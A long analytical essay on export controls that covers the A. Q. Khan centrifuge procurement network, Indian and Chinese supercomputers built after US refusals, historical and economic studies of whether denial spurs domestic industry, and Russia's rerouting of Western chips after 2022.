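The gas centrifuge that Pakistan's engineers copied in the 1970s was good enough to make material for a bomb, so they did not have to keep up with later models. The Soviet Union, by contrast, needed a steady supply of foreign samples because the computers it copied kept changing. Pakistan got the centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and the parts mostly from European companies, then learned to make many of the parts itself. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist in charge of the project, later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, partly through the same suppliers.

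### What a centrifuge does

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is making the explosive material, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). This can be done by producing plutonium in a reactor and separating it from the spent fuel (reprocessing), or by enriching uranium. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the lighter kind that can sustain a chain reaction. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast, so that the heavier kind gathers towards the wall and the gas nearer the middle contains slightly more uranium-235. Because each machine separates so little, operators connect thousands of them in cascades. The same technology can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

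A centrifuge has roughly a hundred different components, and many of them resemble parts for ordinary machines. In 2004 Malaysian police showed photographs of seized components to the country's nuclear experts, who could not say for certain that they came from a centrifuge. The licensing board replied that the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components", according to the police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). A customs officer would have been even less likely to recognise them.

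### Khan in the Netherlands

Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, started the weapons programme in January 1972, a month after the country lost a war with India. His officials first planned to use plutonium and negotiated with a French company for a reprocessing plant. India's nuclear test in May 1974 made supplier governments much more cautious about such sales. Later that year Khan, then living in the Netherlands, wrote to Bhutto offering to help with enrichment, as Perkovich (2006) recounts in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?*.

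Since May 1972 Khan had worked for an Amsterdam engineering firm, a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German consortium that developed centrifuges for civilian nuclear fuel. His job covered only material marked confidential, but he got access to top-secret files and left in December 1975 with copied designs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*. He also worked briefly at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating classified West German documents. A Dutch official told Time for its article *PAKISTAN* that Khan used these documents to compile a complete list of the plant's subcontractors and suppliers. The list may have been as useful as the designs, because Pakistan's buyers could use it to find companies that already knew how to make each part.

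The United States had worked with the three Urenco countries since 1960 to keep centrifuge technology secret (Burr, *Maintain Impediments*, 2019). Once that secrecy failed, export controls on parts were the main remaining obstacle. Dutch authorities suspected Khan of spying in 1975 and may have had the best chance to stop him.

### Buying just below the control threshold

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's original "trigger list" covered equipment made specifically for nuclear use, which members could export only if international inspectors would have access to it. The list left out dual-use goods such as the inverter, an electrical device that controls the speed of motors in centrifuges and many other kinds of machinery.

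Emerson Industrial Controls, of Swindon, England, had a £1.25 million contract to supply 12 large inverters for Pakistan, according to NonPro Archive's *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), a summary of a British government file. In July 1978 the MP Frank Allaun asked whether the trade secretary had approved the sale. The minister replied that Emerson would have needed a licence only if the goods had been on the control list, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 26 July 1978 vol 954 c787W* (1978). The government added inverters to the list that November. Allaun said in 1979 that a third of the order had left for Pakistan before the listing.

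Even a complete halt might not have achieved much. NonPro Archive's summary, *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), notes that the buyer already had similar inverters from an earlier contract, trained engineers, and enough design information for an ordinary electronics manufacturer to make more. Pakistan soon learned to copy them. Britain also asked other suppliers to control inverters, but some hesitated. One West German diplomat was confident that his country had "more than adequate controls", although Pakistan had already made significant purchases there, according to the National Security Archive (2011).

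As suppliers tightened their rules, Pakistan's buyers changed their orders to avoid them. They bought individual components instead of complete units, and unfinished pieces that the control lists did not necessarily cover, according to *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007). Mark Fitzpatrick also edited *Nuclear Black Markets*, a 2007 dossier on the network by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. Peter Griffin, a British engineer who supplied Khan for 25 years, boasted that his shipments complied with whatever controls were in force at the time.

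Others also adjusted quantities and specifications to avoid controls. Alfred Hempel, a German dealer who supplied India, often sent heavy water, which some reactors need, in lots of just under 1,000 kilograms, because larger ones required notification. Iraq imported machine tools without the laser alignment systems that would have made them illegal to export from the United States, and fitted the lasers after delivery. Buyers can see from a published threshold what they can order without a licence, and Nvidia later used published thresholds in the same way to design chips such as the H20.

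When an item did need a licence, the network lied about the customer. South African court documents cited by Fitzpatrick describe how two members forged orders for German flow meters by altering genuine earlier orders from an innocent company, then shipped the meters from South Africa to Dubai. At least some of these suppliers were in the business for money. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that, according to court papers, a member of the network in South Africa also had flow-meter units made for India, Pakistan's main enemy.

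### Learning to make the parts

In June 1978 Khan wrote to a friend in Canada that his team had carried out its first successful test. A delivery of parts had also arrived, he wrote, "and like this we can increase the speed of our work", according to letters published by Common Dreams (2007). Pakistan was already making centrifuges, but its pace still depended on imports.

The US government tried to exploit this dependence. By August 1981 it had sent other governments about 300 formal requests to stop particular sales to Pakistan. One stated aim was to force Pakistan to make the goods domestically, which American officials assumed would slow it down because it was short of engineers.

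Pakistan responded by buying samples together with the machines needed to reproduce them. In 1981–82, for example, Pakistani agents tried to buy both metal components for nuclear weapons and the precision lathes used to make them, according to Fitzpatrick. The country never became fully self-sufficient, and in 2007 Fitzpatrick told reporters that its weapons programme still depended to some extent on smuggling.

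### From buyer to supplier

By the late 1980s Khan had a growing stock of outdated centrifuges, tested designs and suppliers who wanted more orders. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, a 2005 article by Albright and Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, reports that his first major customer was Iran, which received help with centrifuges in 1987. In the mid-1990s Iran also obtained about 500 centrifuges, some retired from Pakistan's programme. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, told Malaysian police that he had forwarded two containers of used machines to Iran and that the buyer paid about $3 million in cash, carried in two briefcases.

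The extent of the Pakistani state's involvement is still disputed. Khan confessed in 2004 and said he had acted alone, which many experts doubted. Fitzpatrick thinks the state authorised and paid for Khan's purchases for Pakistan, but that the sales to Libya were almost entirely private. Albright and Hinderstein are more critical of successive Pakistani governments, which denied the smuggling and blocked investigations for almost two decades.

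Libya's order was the largest. Khan first offered its officials centrifuge technology in January 1984, but they decided it was beyond their country's scientific and industrial abilities, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled machines and components for 200 more. After September 2000 it ordered 5,000 machines of a better model, then raised the order to 10,000, which required about a million components. The network contracted workshops to make the components and moved goods through companies in 13 countries.

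One of these workshops was Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a factory with about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam, Malaysia. Tahir told the company that he needed parts for the oil and gas industry. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German firm, a purchase that required no licence, and machined it into 14 kinds of component. Urs Tinner, a Swiss consultant whom Tahir had placed there, took back the drawings whenever the staff finished a part. Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent four shipments to Dubai, where the network repackaged goods for Libya. The whole order was worth about $3.4 million. Malaysia has since become a transit point for AI servers bound for China.

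The Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what the parts were for. The government had a reason to welcome that finding, since the prime minister's son was SCOPE's majority shareholder (Taipei Times, 2004). But Albright and Hinderstein also thought the owners seemed unaware.

On 4 October 2003 officials searched the German-owned ship *BBC China* in the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers of components bound for Libya. American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, so the seizure owed more to spying than to export licensing. But the searchers missed centrifuge parts from Turkey on the same ship, and Tahir said he sent another consignment through Dubai two weeks later. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December and handed over what it had received.

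### How suppliers changed the rules

In 1978 Britain wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control dual-use goods as well. The group did so only in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq's secret weapons programme had bought abroad. Its new dual-use list included machine tools and special materials, but not the aluminium that SCOPE bought a decade later.

Catch-all controls address this problem by allowing officials to refuse the export of any item, listed or not, that may be intended for a weapons programme. The United States and many other countries already had such rules when the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided in May 2004 that all its members should adopt them. Members also agreed to consider whether a requested item's specifications fell just below the limit for control.

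A catch-all rule gives a government the legal power to stop such a sale, but someone still has to suspect it. The rule could have helped with the Emerson inverters in 1978, when an MP was warning ministers and had named the company and the destination. It would probably have done little about the aluminium, because the seller saw a Malaysian engineering firm buying ordinary metal.

The network also benefited from differences between countries' export controls. Turkey and South Africa belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but enforced its rules poorly, and other members sent goods to companies there with almost no checks on how they would be used. Malaysia was not a member. In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have effective export controls. Fitzpatrick regretted that the resolution set no common standards.

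Penalties were often light. In 1984 US customs agents arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani who was trying to smuggle out switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. His punishment under a plea bargain was deportation, according to History News Network's *Declassified State Department Documents Disclose Internal U.S. Government Debate*. An official at the US arms control agency suspected that the State Department had influenced the outcome to protect relations with Pakistan. By 2007 only a few of the roughly 40 people publicly linked to Khan's network were in prison.

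### Did the controls fail?

The controls did not stop Pakistan from building nuclear weapons. It tested them in 1998, and its enrichment plants were still expanding in 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025). It is harder to say whether the controls delayed Pakistan in building them.

One way to estimate the delay is to compare forecasts with what happened. In January 1979 US intelligence thought Pakistan could test a bomb made with enriched uranium by 1983, and more likely in 1984. Perkovich dates its first rudimentary weapon capability to 1987, which suggests a delay of three or four years. That estimate is very weak. The forecasters may have been wrong again, since nine months earlier the CIA had written that even a crude device was "probably many years away", according to documents in the National Security Archive's *The United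 States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). Ordinary engineering trouble could also explain the gap. Khan claimed that his plant was producing weapon-grade uranium by 1982.

Officials at the time disagreed about the effect of export controls. According to the January 1979 intelligence report, the controls would "marginally complicate" the programme, because Pakistan had probably acquired the critical technology already. In 1981 Richard Williamson of the US arms control agency called the effort to block sales "relatively successful", especially for enrichment. He cited centrifuge rotors that never left Switzerland and a French order that was stopped after 1,000 parts had gone through. But his own agency had helped run the campaign, and he did not say how much time the campaign gained.

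The figures for extra cost are also poor, because they cover only purchases that succeeded and leave out cancelled orders, wasted time and the cost of building factories at home. Khan said in a 1999 interview that front companies in places such as Japan and Singapore charged commissions of 15 to 25 percent, according to exportcontrols.info, a website of Albright's institute. Fitzpatrick puts the premium at up to 50 percent above the market price. Even a 50 percent premium would hardly have deterred a government that regarded the bomb as a matter of national survival.

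Export controls worked most clearly against the plutonium route. France cancelled the reprocessing plant in 1978 under American pressure, and the site remained an empty shell for decades. But the difficulty of getting that plant had already helped turn Pakistan towards enrichment, which US intelligence was not watching for. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and largely stopped punishing it for the nuclear programme. Pakistan therefore succeeded partly because governments chose not to enforce their controls.

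Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues against relying on export controls because the basic centrifuge, a 1960s design, is now within reach of nearly all states. He argues that governments should pay more attention to why countries want nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that, by his count, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with few technical and human resources.

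Libya fits this view poorly. It had money, a foreign expert for about a decade and later the most complete supplier on the black market, yet it did not run a single centrifuge successfully until 2000 and never finished a cascade. The IAEA found that the network had delivered large quantities of components for the better model but none of the rotating parts. A South African company had tried to make the rotors and failed. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could still have assembled its plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. Pakistan had Khan's knowledge of the Dutch programme and engineers who could turn imported parts into working machines, neither of which Libya could simply buy from the network in Dubai.

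## Supercomputers in India and China, and whether denial speeds up domestic development

American officials expected Pakistan to slow down if it had to make its own centrifuge parts. Critics of export controls usually predict instead that a country unable to buy a technology will build it, and may gain an industry it would not otherwise have started. They often point to India and China, which both built well-known supercomputers after the United States refused to sell them machines or processors. The strength of this evidence depends largely on dates, because a refusal cannot have caused a programme that had already begun.

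### India's PARAM 8000

In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy a Cray X-MP, an American supercomputer, for weather forecasting. US officials feared it could also help with nuclear weapons and missiles. They refused to sell the two-processor model but eventually let India have a one-processor model under supervision. Kuvelkar (2019), in *C-DAC's PARAM*, gives the refusal as the reason India founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988. According to The Better India, Vijay Bhatkar, who led the project, told the prime minister that the whole effort, including the new institution, would cost less than a Cray.

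A Cray got its speed from one or a few very fast, specially designed processors. C-DAC's engineers instead connected many ordinary processors to work in parallel. For a weather forecast, a programmer divides the map into blocks and gives one to each processor. Each processor calculates how temperature, pressure and wind will change in its block over the next few minutes, sends the values along the edges to the processors for the neighbouring blocks, then repeats this for the following few minutes. The PARAM 8000, finished in 1991, used transputers, processors that the British company Inmos had designed with built-in links for this kind of exchange.

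Some of the work in any program has to run in sequence, which limits how much extra processors can help. If that share is *s*, *N* processors can speed the program up by at most 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*). With 256 processors and *s* at 5 percent, the program runs less than 19 times faster than on one processor, even before counting the time spent waiting for messages. A PARAM 8000 with 256 transputers could in theory perform a billion operations a second, but in practice it reached 100 to 200 million. A single X-MP processor could reach more than 200 million, so the popular claim that PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had asked for cannot be right.

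The project cost somewhat more than Bhatkar had promised. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reported that it took 300 person-years of work and 370 million rupees, compared with up to 300 million rupees for an advanced Cray, though the money also paid for an institution that went on to build more machines. N. Vittal, a former head of India's electronics department, told the magazine that there was "a big shadow between potential and full realisation".

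India probably would not have founded C-DAC without the refusal, but Indian work on parallel computing had already begun. The national aeronautical laboratory in Bangalore had built a small parallel computer, the Flosolver, in 1986. C-DAC also continued to depend on foreign processors, first British transputers, then Intel's i860 and later Sun's SPARC, both American. US controls covered complete supercomputers, and a single transputer was far less powerful than that. The refusal led India to develop a group of engineers skilled at connecting and programming processors, but not a processor industry.

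### Tianhe-2 and the Sunway TaihuLight

In 2013 China's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest computer. The National University of Defense Technology had built it with tens of thousands of Intel processors and planned to add newer ones in 2015. In February 2015 BIS put the university and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List because it believed their computers had been used in nuclear weapons research. Intel could not get a licence to supply the upgrade.

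The university replaced the Intel parts with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. It presented the design in July 2015, three months after the refusal became public, so the work must have started earlier. The upgraded machine entered the rankings in 2018 at 61.4 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second). The original had reached 33.9, according to Fu (2017). The refusal seems to have delayed the upgrade by two or three years and led the university to use a domestic chip where it would otherwise have used Intel's.

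The better-known Chinese response is the Sunway TaihuLight, which took first place in the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in June 2016 with a Chinese-designed processor, the SW26010. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, reports in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) that TaihuLight ran at 93 petaflops on Linpack, the ranking's benchmark, which was 74 percent of its theoretical peak. It used 15.3 megawatts and was about three times as energy-efficient as Tianhe-2.

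On a second benchmark, HPCG, TaihuLight reached only 0.371 petaflops, or 0.3 percent of its peak, and was about a third slower than the Intel-based Tianhe-2. Linpack solves a dense set of equations, so a processor can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. HPCG resembles many scientific simulations, in which the processor uses a number once or twice and then needs another. TaihuLight's processor, the SW26010, can perform 3.1 trillion operations a second but fetch only 136 billion bytes, according to slides from the SC21 supercomputing conference. It therefore has to perform about 23 operations per byte to stay busy. The chip's successor, the SW26010-Pro, is 4.5 times as fast but has only 2.25 times the memory bandwidth, so it has to perform twice as many operations per byte.

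TaihuLight cannot have begun as China's answer to the Intel refusal, though many accounts treat it that way. It took first place fourteen months after news of the refusal, which is too short a time to design a processor, manufacture 40,960 of them and get the whole machine running. A Sunway computer in Jinan had used processors from the same family in 2011. The Next Platform points out that China had been designing several lines of processors at once to hedge against dependence on American suppliers. The refusal may have brought these programmes more money and urgency.

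It is also unclear how original the SW26010 is. Observers noted a strong resemblance to Digital's Alpha processor, but Dongarra questioned the Chinese centre and concluded that the chip was not an Alpha variant, according to The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China's Chart-Topping New Supercomputer*. A later article, *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*, describes the processor family as "inspired" by the Alpha 21164 and presumably much changed since.

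### Phytium and LineShine

Phytium, a company in Tianjin, designed processors for later Tianhe machines and for ordinary servers. The processors used an instruction set from the British company Arm, and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan using American equipment. In April 2021 BIS put Phytium, the designers of the Sunway chips and four more supercomputing centres on the Entity List, and TSMC stopped accepting new orders from Phytium. China had replaced Intel's design in these machines but still needed a foreign factory, so US officials could again interrupt supply.

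One of the four centres, in Shenzhen, has since built a computer called LineShine. Hardware development began in 2023, two years after the listing, so LineShine is more plausibly a response to US controls than TaihuLight was. It reaches 2,198 petaflops on Linpack, about a fifth more than El Capitan, the fastest American machine in Dongarra's comparison, and uses roughly the same energy per operation. It also largely avoids TaihuLight's memory problem because its processors have high-bandwidth memory in the same package.

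| Machine | Processors | Linpack, petaflops | HPCG, petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 (China, 2013) | Intel | 33.9 | 0.58 |
| Sunway TaihuLight (China, 2016) | SW26010, Chinese design | 93 | 0.37 |
| El Capitan (United States, 2024) | AMD | 1,809 | 17.4 |
| LineShine (China, 2026) | LX2, custom Chinese design using Arm's instruction set | 2,198 | 21–22 |

*Sources: Fu; Dongarra.*

The machine's builders have not said who manufactures the LX2 or by what process, so outsiders cannot tell how much of LineShine's success is due to Chinese factories and how much to foreign parts. A fast scientific computer is also a poor measure of a country's capacity for AI. At 16-bit precision, which is common in AI training, LineShine as a whole performs about as well as 11,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is sixty times that.

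### Cotton spinning under Napoleon's blockade

Nobody can observe what India or China would have built without the refusals, so economists have looked for episodes in which a restriction can be studied by comparing the people it affected with a similar group that escaped it. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found one in the Napoleonic Wars of 1803–15, when France and its allies tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe. Some goods still got through, but the blockade forced trade onto longer routes. The effective distance to London grew markedly for northern France and changed much less for the south.

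Juhász collected counts of mechanical cotton spindles from handwritten industrial surveys and traced trade routes through a shipping newspaper. Regions that lost more of their access to British goods expanded mechanised spinning more. A region at the 75th percentile of the trade shock is predicted to have added more capacity than one at the 25th, and the difference is about equal to the average region's entire capacity at the end of the blockade. One additional spindle in 1812 led to about three more in 1840 and five or six in 1887. In the published version, Juhász (2018) reports that the favoured regions also had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the century, but not later.

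This is the best evidence that an interruption of trade can start an industry that survives. But the blockade protected French spinners from British yarn, a finished product. Britain also restricted the technology itself by banning the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. That ban probably slowed France down. French engineers had blueprints and some help from English and Irish engineers, but little access to the experience that comes with machines and trained workers. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies and Britain had 18,000. At the start of the blockade, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

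Controls on AI chips combine both kinds of restriction. A ban on finished Nvidia chips resembles the blockade because it removes a competitor from the Chinese market, while a ban on chipmaking equipment resembles the British ban on machines. Juhász's result supports the idea that the chip ban could help Chinese chip companies, and her historical account suggests that the equipment ban would hold them back.

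The French gains may also have been less impressive than they look. The economic history blogger pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, points out that "mechanised" spinning could still mean a machine that a worker cranked by hand, and that much of the industry in Normandy remained small and old-fashioned decades later. French tariffs continued long after the war, and pseudoerasmus suspects that they helped keep the industry behind Britain's. Juhász found that French cotton exports grew substantially after the war, which is some evidence that part of the industry could compete. But according to the American Economic Association (2017), she has warned against using her work to argue for protection today, because companies can now move technology and people around the world much faster.

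### Research and patents at Chinese companies

Recent studies of China mostly measure research spending and patents. Research spending measures effort. A patent application is slightly better evidence of success, but it does not show that a product works, that a factory can make it cheaply or that anyone would choose it over the foreign original. Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from treating effort as success.

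The most detailed study, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines a 2007 US rule that restricted the sale of certain dual-use goods to China for military purposes. A draft of the rule covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 before it took effect. The study uses data on about 10,000 firms from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese companies that had imported goods in the remaining 59 categories with companies that had imported only goods in the 18 dropped categories.

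Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to their earlier average. Total imports of these goods fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. The affected companies raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Patent applications related to the controlled technologies rose by 65.1 percent. Private companies accounted for most of the response.

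Related patent applications by Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods rose by 361 percent, but from a very low base. For every hundred suppliers, the increase was seven applications a year, compared with about two before. The estimate may also be too high, because Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule. Companies that had tried to replace American goods and failed would often be missing from those records.

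The main result has weaknesses too. BIS chose which products to drop partly based on whether other countries sold them, so companies importing those products may have differed from the start from companies importing the products it kept. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely on size, growth and earlier research, the effect on patents remained, but the effect on research spending was no longer statistically significant. A third method gave similar but much less certain estimates, probably because it needed complete records and so used far fewer companies.

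The companies' sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison group, while their profits did not change significantly. One would expect this if they were spending more to make up for a loss. The findings do not show that the companies caught up, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the additional research led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

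Companies that the United States restricts by name seem to fare worse. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) found that US sanctions reduced both the number and the quality of these companies' patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. The damage was smaller for companies that already had many patents or worked in fields where China was close to the American frontier. US companies also became less willing to bring their inventions to China, and their patent applications there fell by 12 to 40 percent in the restricted fields relative to other fields, according to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025).

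*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) partly reconciles these results. Using patent citations and company accounts from 2000 to 2021, it found that sanctioned companies and their customers lost profits and produced less innovation, while companies further up the supply chain became more productive and did more original research. Losing a foreign input hurts a company but gives a customer to the domestic company that might replace that input. This pattern fits the supplier results from the 2007 rule but not the rise in importers' patents. One possible reason is that the 2007 rule was fairly mild. It left some imports legal and did not single out companies, so the importers could keep working with American partners.

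Han and colleagues also found that in sectors where Chinese and American technology had diverged, Chinese companies filed more patents but had lower profits, productivity and stock market values. They call this "reinventing the wheel". In their data, China's dependence on US technology has declined since peaking around 2009, well before the controls of recent years. Such measures depend on which patents they include. Researchers often study only the Chinese patents that their owners also filed in the United States, which make up 1 percent of the total, according to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026).

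### What US suppliers lose

Controls might also backfire in the United States, because US companies fund research partly with revenue from Chinese customers. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined what happened to US suppliers after BIS restricted one of their Chinese customers. They compared these suppliers with US companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China.

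The suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5 percent more than expected within 20 days, or $857 million per company. The widely quoted loss of $130 billion is the total for the 156 suppliers in the sample. It is a loss of market value, based on investors' expectations. Over the following three years, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent. They also cut off unrestricted Chinese customers, presumably because they feared re-exports, and found no significant replacements at home or in allied countries.

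The restricted Chinese companies adapted more easily. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue, especially those in US-allied countries. But the number of suppliers does not show whether the new ones were as good. Crosignani and colleagues could also trace supply relationships for only 92 of the 732 Chinese organisations on the US lists. Those 92 were probably among the larger ones, with more choice of suppliers.

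ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from a Washington think tank that often speaks for the technology industry, warns that lost Chinese sales could lead US chipmakers to spend less on research. That is plausible, but the New York Fed paper by Crosignani and colleagues offers only limited support. It found no significant cut in the suppliers' capital investment and did not report on their research spending. Makers of AI chips have also had more orders than they can fill in recent years, so they should find it easier than most companies to replace a lost customer.

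### When China restricted rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers need, mostly in small amounts, for magnets, catalysts, batteries and electronics. In July 2010 China, which mined nearly all of them, cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent. A dispute with Japan followed in September, with reports that shipments had stopped completely. Prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level. China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

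Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied how manufacturers outside China responded. They measured each industry's exposure by how much of each metal it used and how hard that metal was to replace, then compared more and less exposed industries from 2002 to 2018. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average held 7.4 percent more patents for using rare earths efficiently or avoiding them. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points faster a year, while Chinese industries showed no such gain.

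Manufacturers got around the shortage mainly by using less of the rare-earth metals. A Korean company, for example, redesigned a position sensor to work without a rare-earth magnet, citing the price rise. New mines outside China opened slowly and produced less than planned, despite the high prices. The equivalent for AI would be a Chinese developer learning to train a model with fewer chips, rather than learning to make the chips.

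The effects are modest and relative. Exposed industries did better than less exposed ones, but this does not show that the restrictions made any country richer. In the model that Alfaro and colleagues built to interpret the results, other countries suffer considerable losses while technology stays the same, and adaptation later removes almost all of them. The surge in patents faded after 2015, once the metals were easy to buy again. The companies that adapted, such as Toyota and Hitachi, were already among the world's most advanced and could still buy every other input they needed.

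### The argument that controls backfire

The best argument that controls backfire is that they give domestic suppliers customers. A Chinese company that can buy the leading foreign product has little reason to try an unproven domestic one. Once it loses access, it becomes an early customer of a domestic supplier, which gains revenue and learns what faults to fix. The example of the French spindles suggests that such a start can matter for decades. The foreign seller loses revenue while the control lasts and may not get the customer back afterward. On this reading, the control delays China for a while but helps create a permanent competitor. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* draws roughly that conclusion from the New York Fed paper and a study of Chinese manufacturers.

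Defenders of export controls can accept that the controls increase domestic effort. Controls are meant to keep a rival behind during a period that matters, and a rival that works harder can still be further behind than if it had bought the product. The importers in the 2007 study did more research and sold less. Much of the effort would have happened anyway. The Sunway processors came before the Intel refusal, and China's 2014 semiconductor plan came before the recent controls. New customers do little for a supplier that cannot get the machines to make its product, as Britain's cotton policy showed and Phytium found when it lost its factory.

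The defenders' case is stronger when a control covers both a product and the means of making it, and when domestic companies are far from matching the foreign version. When domestic companies can almost make the product already, the critics have the stronger case, because a ban removes a foreign competitor without reducing capability much. These studies can't settle the question for AI chips, because Liu's data end in 2013, Han's in 2021 and Crosignani's in 2023, only about a year after the United States began to restrict advanced chips together with the equipment to make them.

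## Russia after 2022: Western chips through Hong Kong, Turkey and Central Asia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its arms factories depended on foreign chips that no domestic industry could replace. India and China had taken years to build their supercomputers, but Russia needed parts within months, so it bought them through other countries. Economists have studied this trade more closely than any earlier case of rerouting, but estimates of how much got through were still changing in October 2026.

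### Ordinary chips in missiles and drones

Twelve jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one, restricted exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They included the United States, Britain and Japan, as well as Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the world's chips. Controls imposed in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, had aimed mainly at its oil and gas industry. According to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), the new controls were meant to weaken Russia's ability to fight the war and rebuild its army afterwards. They covered arms, dual-use technology and a growing range of industrial goods. In June 2024 alone, BIS added 522 customs categories to the US list. China and Turkey, two of Russia's main trading partners, did not join.

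Most of the chips that matter for weapons are cheap. A cruise missile or long-range drone needs a satellite-navigation receiver, a modest processor, some memory and voltage regulators to find its position and steer along its planned route. These parts resemble components in cars and household appliances, so a performance threshold like the one for AI chips would miss nearly all of them.

Investigators can identify many of these parts from markings on wreckage. *Officials warn of transshipment risks as strategic tech reaches Russia* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Ukraine found Japanese-made components in about 90 percent of the cruise missiles and drones that Russia used in attacks, and that most were civilian parts that had come through third countries. *US authorities investigate Analog Devices, AMD, Intel and Texas Instruments* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) reports that those four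 American companies made more than 40 percent of the components in Russian weapons, presumably counting only the components that investigators could identify. In November, *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (YAC News, 2026) reported that a Geran-4, a Russian-built drone based on Iran's Shahed, was shot down over the Kyiv region and contained US chips dated March 2026. The chips were less than nine months old when the drone was shot down, so they cannot have come from a pre-war stockpile.

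BIS worked with the EU, Japan and Britain on a Common High Priority List of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. The list is meant to help companies and customs officers decide what to check first. It had 38 items in July 2023 and 50 by February 2024, according to BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024). Each item is a six-digit customs code of the kind most countries use in their trade records. Code 854231, for example, covers processors and controllers. The codes make trade easy to track across borders, but a single code can cover both the processor in a missile and the one in a washing machine.

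The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks trade in these goods every quarter. The April and July 2026 issues of its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger et al., 2026; Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found large differences between the list's tiers.

| Tier | Goods | Change after February 2022, according to official trade data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Hong Kong replaces the Netherlands as the main supplier, with smaller volumes |
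| 2 | Wireless, satellite-navigation and some basic electronic parts | Russia's non-Chinese suppliers charge less than the world price |
| 3.A | Other electronic components, navigation equipment, cameras | Imports from India surge and collapse in 2024 |
| 3.B | Bearings, optics and other mechanical parts | Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand replace much of the Western supply |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Russia pays well above the world price |
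| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | Imports rise, mostly from China and at a high price |

*Sources: Risinger and colleagues; Risinger and Hilgenstock.*

### How mirror statistics reveal rerouting

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so economists use mirror statistics, the records that its trading partners keep of the same trade. *High-priority battlefield items and television sets* (Korhonen and Simola, 2024) uses partners' export figures to estimate Russia's imports. Where both countries in a trade publish figures, researchers can also compare them to find goods that left one country and never reached the other.

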